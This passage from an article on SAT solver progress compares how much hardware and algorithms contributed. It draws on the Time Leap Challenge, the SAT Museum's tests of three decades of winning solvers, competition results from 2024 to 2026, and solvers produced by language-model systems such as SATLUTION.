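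The software gain also depends on the machine. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 SAT Race, solved 187 instances on the new machine, almost as many as Glucose. On the old machine it solved only 72, which is 33 fewer than Glucose and 11 fewer than MiniSat from 2008. Similarly, the 2019 version of the solver Lingeling solved 67 instances on the old machine, fewer than the 85 its 2013 version solved.

Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation. MapleSat19 stores information even about learned clauses it has deleted, so they considered whether it ran out of memory, but they did not observe this. They suspect that its data structures need large caches and that its developers had tuned it closely to modern hardware. CaDiCaL, which is just as recent, performed well on both machines, so a new solver can still work well on old hardware. But some of the improvements since 2008 evidently work only on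 newer machines, and crediting them to either software or hardware is arbitrary.

Paul Christiano raised the same problem for chess in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* He wanted to divide progress into better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. He proposed measuring how little computation a new engine needs to beat an old one, and how much an old engine needs to beat a new one. For the first test, he recommended the modern engine that works best on a very small computer, even if it is not the current champion. By that rule, Glucose represents modern SAT solvers on the Pentium III better than MapleSat19 does.

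*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports a partial test of this kind. The 2013 version of the engine Stockfish needed 32 times as much computation to match the 2021 version, while a good desktop processor had become about eight times as fast at running the engine. In this test, algorithms accounted for 50–70% of the improvement in playing strength and hardware for the rest. The range is wide because the gap between the two versions looks larger when Stockfish plays only against itself than when it plays other engines.

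The experiment limited memory and cores, so it measured only part of the gain from newer hardware. The new machine had 128 GB of memory, but each run could use only 0.4% of it. Raising the limit to 1 GB made very little difference for the solvers Fichte and colleagues tried. However, the benchmark set excludes the largest recent instances, which some solvers might not be able to run on at all without more memory.

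The software gain could also have been considerably different with another benchmark set. Biere and colleagues ran siege and CaDiCaL on the same machine. CaDiCaL solved about twice as many instances from the 2011 competition (229 versus 117) but nearly five times as many of the 2022 instances (266 versus 56).

### Does algorithmic progress dominate?

In 2023, Fichte and colleagues made a much stronger claim about the experiment in *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, published in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*. They concluded that "algorithmic progress dominates and drives today's SAT solving". Three of the article's four authors had run the experiment; the fourth, Daniel Le Berre, was a long-standing organiser of the SAT competitions.

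The data do not support this. The article cites the 2020 version, which favours software more than the revision does, but even in that version the virtual best solvers tied and software accounted for 56% of the gain. In the revision, software's share was 51%, and small changes in the choice of solvers push it below half. The results fit much better with the experimenters' own conclusion in both versions, that algorithms were at least as important as hardware. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) also interprets the experiment as showing that the two were equally important.

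"Dominates" would be fair if the race had started with DPLL, but it did not. The word "today's" suggests another possible defence. The article mentions that single cores have improved more slowly since the 2000s, so software could account for most of the recent progress even if hardware kept pace with it over the whole period. The race cannot test this because its two machines are twenty years apart.

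The revision's results for other solvers give some reason for doubt. On the old machine, where results were well below the 200-instance ceiling, the best of the 2003 solvers in the race solved 43 instances, MiniSat from 2008 solved 83, Lingeling from 2013 solved 85 and Glucose from 2016 solved 105. About two-thirds of the software gain therefore came by 2008, although some later improvements may need newer hardware to show their full effect.

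## Thirty years of winning solvers on one machine

João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah, who designed the GRASP solver, said in talks in 2019 and 2023 that SAT solving had seen "no major performance breakthrough" in close to two decades. Biere and colleagues disagreed and built the SAT Museum to test the claim.

### Collecting and repairing the solvers

The museum's main comparison covers 24 solvers. Most won a competition between 2002 and 2022, and the oldest, Boehm1, won the first competition in 1992. When collection began in 2019, many download links were dead, and some designers had to search their old computers for the code. BerkMin (2003) and abcdSAT (2015) survive only as executables.

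Making the old code run under a modern compiler took nearly 10,000 lines of patches. Several old solvers had a maximum length for lines or clauses and silently cut off anything longer, so they solved a different formula from the one in the file. Marques-Silva himself supplied a patched version of GRASP. After the repairs, the solvers' answers never conflicted, whereas wrong answers had undermined the first version of the Time Leap Challenge.

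Every solver ran on the same type of processor, a 2.1 GHz Intel Xeon from 2016, with up to 127 GB of memory and 5,000 seconds per instance. The 2,000 instances come from the main tracks of six competitions. The table shows how many instances some of the solvers finished, based on results that Biere and colleagues presented in 2023. The last column is the total for the six sets, which may count a few instances twice because organisers reuse some of them.

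| Solver | 2002 (of 100) | 2011 (of 300) | 2019 (of 400) | 2020 (of 400) | 2021 (of 400) | 2022 (of 400) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boehm1 (1992) | 2 | 19 | 17 | 24 | 57 | 14 | 133 |
| GRASP (1997) | 3 | 35 | 2 | 14 | 18 | 7 | 79 |
| Chaff (2001) | 32 | 103 | 32 | 24 | 51 | 47 | 289 |
| BerkMin (2003) | 48 | 125 | 48 | 47 | 69 | 77 | 414 |
| SatELite-GTI (2005) | 64 | 156 | 135 | 83 | 118 | 148 | 704 |
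| MiniSat (2008) | 67 | 193 | 178 | 112 | 184 | 190 | 924 |
| Glucose (2011) | 75 | 212 | 187 | 140 | 184 | 191 | 989 |
| Lingeling (2014) | 74 | 203 | 187 | 162 | 196 | 205 | 1,027 |
| MapleCOMSPS (2016) | 74 | 217 | 217 | 179 | 228 | 237 | 1,152 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 80 | 235 | 234 | 206 | 244 | 245 | 1,244 |
| Kissat (2020) | 80 | 242 | 258 | 248 | 276 | 276 | 1,380 |
| Kissat-MAB (2021) | 80 | 245 | 251 | 271 | 284 | 284 | 1,415 |
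| Kissat-MAB-HyWalk (2022) | 80 | 249 | 256 | 277 | 290 | 281 | 1,433 |

Recent solvers outperform older ones on every set. The total has grown about fivefold since Chaff and more than tripled since BerkMin, so solvers clearly kept improving over those two decades. Whether any of this was a "breakthrough" depends partly on the definition, since many modest improvements could produce the same totals.

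In most years, the winner solved few more instances than the previous year's winner. The winners of 2012 and 2013 each solved 1,001 instances, and those of 2017 and 2018 solved 1,200 and 1,202. Biere and colleagues see a leap every three to five years. Progress was slow even by that standard from 2008 to 2014, with a gain of only 103 instances, compared with 136 from MapleSat19 to Kissat alone.

The order is not perfectly chronological. On the 2002 instances, MapleSat19 ties with the three later winners. More surprisingly, Boehm1, a DPLL solver, beats GRASP on the four newest sets, although GRASP introduced clause learning. *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2024) presents an extended version of the experiment on 5,355 instances from past competitions. Boehm1 again beat GRASP, solving 831 instances to GRASP's 795, while Chaff solved 1,715. Posit, the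 DPLL solver that GRASP had easily beaten in Marques-Silva's timings, solved 865.

Clause learning on its own therefore did little for this mix of instances, and the large gain came when Chaff implemented it faster. One likely reason is that GRASP was slow at choosing decisions, which matters more on the large formulas of later competitions.

### Techniques behind the jumps

The museum's first big jump comes around 2005, and Biere and colleagues attribute it to preprocessing. SatELite-GTI, the 2005 winner, ran a preprocessor called SatELite and then passed the simplified formula to MiniSat. The most important technique in SatELite is bounded variable elimination. To eliminate a variable x, the preprocessor uses resolution to combine each clause that contains x with each clause that contains (not x), and then deletes the originals. For example, the three clauses

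(x or a) and (x or b) and (not x or c)

become (a or c) and (b or c). The new formula is satisfiable exactly when the old one is, and the solver can work out a value for x at the end. "Bounded" means that the preprocessor eliminates a variable only if the number of clauses does not increase.

However, the museum's results suggest that preprocessing was not the main cause of this jump. The 2005 version of MiniSat, without SatELite, solved 711 of the 2,000 instances, slightly more than the combination's 704 and far more than BerkMin's 414. MiniSat itself had introduced a way to shorten learned clauses and lower-overhead bookkeeping for choosing decisions. Part of the gap also reflects robustness, because 136 of BerkMin's runs ended without an answer for a reason other than the time limit. Preprocessing may have helped more by 2008, when MiniSat had it built in and solved 924 instances, but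 three years of other changes also separate the two versions.

Several smaller improvements followed. Rsat, the 2007 winner, saved the last value of each variable and tried it first when assigning that variable again, so it could restart often without losing much progress. Glucose better predicted which learned clauses would be useful and deleted the rest. PrecoSAT, the 2009 winner, was the first to use inprocessing, which repeats the simplification at intervals during the search.

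The second jump begins in 2016. MapleCOMSPS alternated between two modes, one with few restarts, which suits satisfiable instances, and one with many, which suits unsatisfiable ones. Biere and colleagues attribute the jump to three other changes that solvers adopted over the following years:

- Rephasing resets the remembered values from time to time, so that the solver explores other parts of the search space.
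- Local search starts with a value for every variable and changes one at a time to reduce the number of violated clauses. It cannot prove a formula unsatisfiable, but the main search can use the values it finds as a starting point.
- More aggressive variable elimination simplifies the formula further.

The first two mainly help find solutions, and the results fit this explanation. On the four newest sets combined, the 2022 winner solved 146 more satisfiable instances than MapleSat19 (610 versus 464) but only 29 more unsatisfiable ones (494 versus 465). The evidence for each technique is weaker, because Biere and colleagues compared whole solvers and did not switch the techniques on and off.

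### Tuning and the choice of instances

The last two winners in the museum, Kissat-MAB (2021) and Kissat-MAB-HyWalk (2022), may illustrate the problem of tuning to past competition instances. Kissat-MAB-HyWalk solves six more instances than Kissat-MAB on both the 2020 and 2021 sets, which its developers could use. On the 2022 set, which neither team had seen, it solves three fewer. It also solves slightly fewer of the 5,355 older instances, 3,930 against 3,953. The apparent progress from 2021 to 2022 may therefore be mostly due to tuning or chance.

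Tuning cannot explain the larger gains. Kissat solved 42 more instances than MapleSat19 on the 2020 set, which was new to both solvers at the time. On the 2002 instances, where tuning is least likely, the number solved rose from 32 with Chaff to 80.

Laurent Simon, a designer of Glucose, raised a different objection, that the way recent competitions select instances might favour recent solvers. For example, the 2020 rule against new instances that were easy for MiniSat puts MiniSat and similar solvers at a disadvantage. But recent solvers also lead on the 2011 set, which had different organisers. The 2022 winner solved 249 of its instances and Glucose solved 212.

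The choice of instances can nevertheless change the size of a gain, or even reverse it. The 2023 winner, SBVA-CaDiCaL, does the reverse of variable elimination, adding a new variable wherever this reduces the number of clauses. It solved 285 of the 2023 instances, while the 2022 winner solved only 232. On the 2022 instances, however, it solved 272 and the 2022 winner solved 281. The 2019 version of CaDiCaL, which never won a competition, solved 256 of the 2023 instances, more than any of the three winners that followed it.

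Entrants must submit their own instances, and in 2023 several teams submitted combinatorial problems that suit techniques like this one. Biere and colleagues asked whether this rule had produced a large bias. The reversal between the two years suggests the rule had at least some effect.

The museum's creators also have an interest in the outcome, which they disclosed in the paper after a reviewer pointed it out. All four have entered or organised competitions, and Biere worked on several winning solvers, including Lingeling and Kissat. The creators have published the solvers, patches and logs so that others can check the results.

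### Solvers inside other programs

In competitions, a solver works on each formula separately, but many programs call a solver thousands of times on slightly different formulas. In 2021, Stepan Kochemazov, Alexey Ignatiev and Marques-Silva tested this kind of use with MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible. Biere and colleagues report that, in these tests, the competition winners from 2016 to 2020 improved on MiniSat only on two families of instances.

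This is the best evidence for the sceptics, since it concerns a common use of SAT solvers. The newer techniques may suit this use poorly. If each call is easy, a solver has little chance to make up the time it spends simplifying the formula. A solver that eliminates a variable may also have to restore it when the next call adds a clause containing that variable.

Other tasks that call a solver repeatedly show more progress. A formula's backbone consists of the literals that are true in every solution, and finding it also takes many calls. In a 2023 study of this task by Biere and two co-authors, CaDiCaL beat MiniSat by a wide margin, so each side of the dispute has produced the result that supports its view. An earlier comparison by Bruno Dutertre, on problems about computer arithmetic, found that recent solvers had improved on MiniSat but that competition rank was a poor guide to their performance.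 One solver came second in either his test or the competition and seventh in the other.

The museum ran every solver on one type of machine, so it does not measure how much hardware contributed to the speedup, and its software gains might be considerably different on older hardware. MapleSat19 did poorly on the Time Leap Challenge's old computer, and on the museum's 2022 instances it used up to 15 GB of memory, about 30 times the limit in the Time Leap Challenge. Old solvers benefit from the newer hardware too. GRASP used as much as 84 GB on one instance, far more than any ordinary computer had in 1997.

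### Competitions from 2024 to 2026

A new version of Kissat won the 2024 competition on satisfiable instances, on unsatisfiable instances and overall, ahead of solvers descended from its own earlier versions, according to the University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals*. *SAT Competition 2024* (Heule, Iser and colleagues, 2024) lists it as solving 153 satisfiable instances. A few months earlier, Biere and colleagues had tried a new Kissat on the museum's machines. It solved 301 of the 2022 instances, 17 more than any earlier solver, and 290 of the 2023 instances, five more than SBVA-CaDiCaL. Both sets were public by then, so tuning on them may have contributed.

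AE-Kissat-MAB won in 2025 by solving 327 of 400 instances, followed by Kissat-public with 321. Its lead came entirely from satisfiable instances, of which it solved 173 and Kissat-public solved 163 (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*, 2025). AE-Kissat-MAB solved four fewer unsatisfiable instances than Kissat-public. The organisers had moved to a new cluster with 30 GB of memory instead of 128 GB, and some runs crashed on very large formulas or proofs.

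The 2026 winner, satsuma-iter+kissat, combines Kissat with Satsuma, a tool that uses symmetries in the formula to avoid searching equivalent cases. It solved 276 instances, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a post by SAtRes, a research group in Karlsruhe. This count is not comparable with the previous year's 327.

The same post gives results for the parallel solver Mallob, which solved 300 instances on 32 cores with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 301 on 800 cores with a limit of 200 seconds each. With 25 times as many cores, it solved about as many instances under a time limit one-fifth as long.

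### Solvers written by language models

Language models had already helped to produce the 2025 winner. In *A Self-Optimizing Framework for SAT Solvers*, Ding, Luo and colleagues describe their system, which combines several models with an evolutionary search for better code. An earlier project, *AutoSAT*, let models rewrite only a solver's heuristics, the rules of thumb that guide its search. The resulting solver beat MiniSat on 12 of 19 datasets but Kissat on only four.

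In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, NVIDIA researchers Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) went further with SATLUTION, a system that edits a solver's entire code. It started with five solvers from the 2024 competition. In each of 70 cycles, one language model planned changes and another wrote the code. The system then checked the solver's answers and proofs. If a version passed these checks, the system ran it on the 400 instances from 2024, a test that used 800 processor nodes and took about an hour.

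For the final comparison, Yu and colleagues used the 2025 instances, which had not been used in development, and reran the competition's best solvers on their own machines. The three best SATLUTION solvers solved 347, 345 and 344 instances, compared with 334 for AE-Kissat-MAB and 331 for Kissat-public. This is a fair test of software on fixed hardware, although some of the lead could be luck if the researchers chose the three by their 2025 results. Yu and colleagues call the competition winners human-designed, which is misleading for AE-Kissat-MAB.

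SATLUTION also depended on human knowledge. In a 20-cycle trial without the researchers' initial rules, seven versions failed and eight were much slower. SATLUTION depended on hardware too, because it tested every idea on 800 nodes, which few teams could do. This reliance on hardware fits Hanson's suggestion that better hardware drives algorithmic progress.

In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) had a coding agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write a separate solver from scratch for each of 189 families of instances. The agent could work with 80% of each family's instances, and the researchers kept the other 20% for testing. On average, a solver cost $37 and took an hour and a half to produce.

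Many of these specialised solvers recover the original problem from the formula and solve it by other means. One recognises formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and shows that there are more rooks than the rows can hold. A general solver might need an enormous search to prove this.

Green and colleagues compared the specialists with the virtual best solver of four past competition winners, which is harder to beat than any one of them. The specialists matched or beat it on 64% of the families. They were 12 times as fast on geometric average, or five times as fast including the time to check answers. The test instances were new to the agent but came from the same families as the training instances, so these speedups do not carry over to unfamiliar problems.

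Green and colleagues also combined more than a hundred specialists into a general solver, which they say won "the SAT track" in 2026. A different solver, satsuma-iter+kissat, won the regular main-track prize. SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* places AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers in separate sub-tracks and excludes them from the regular prizes.
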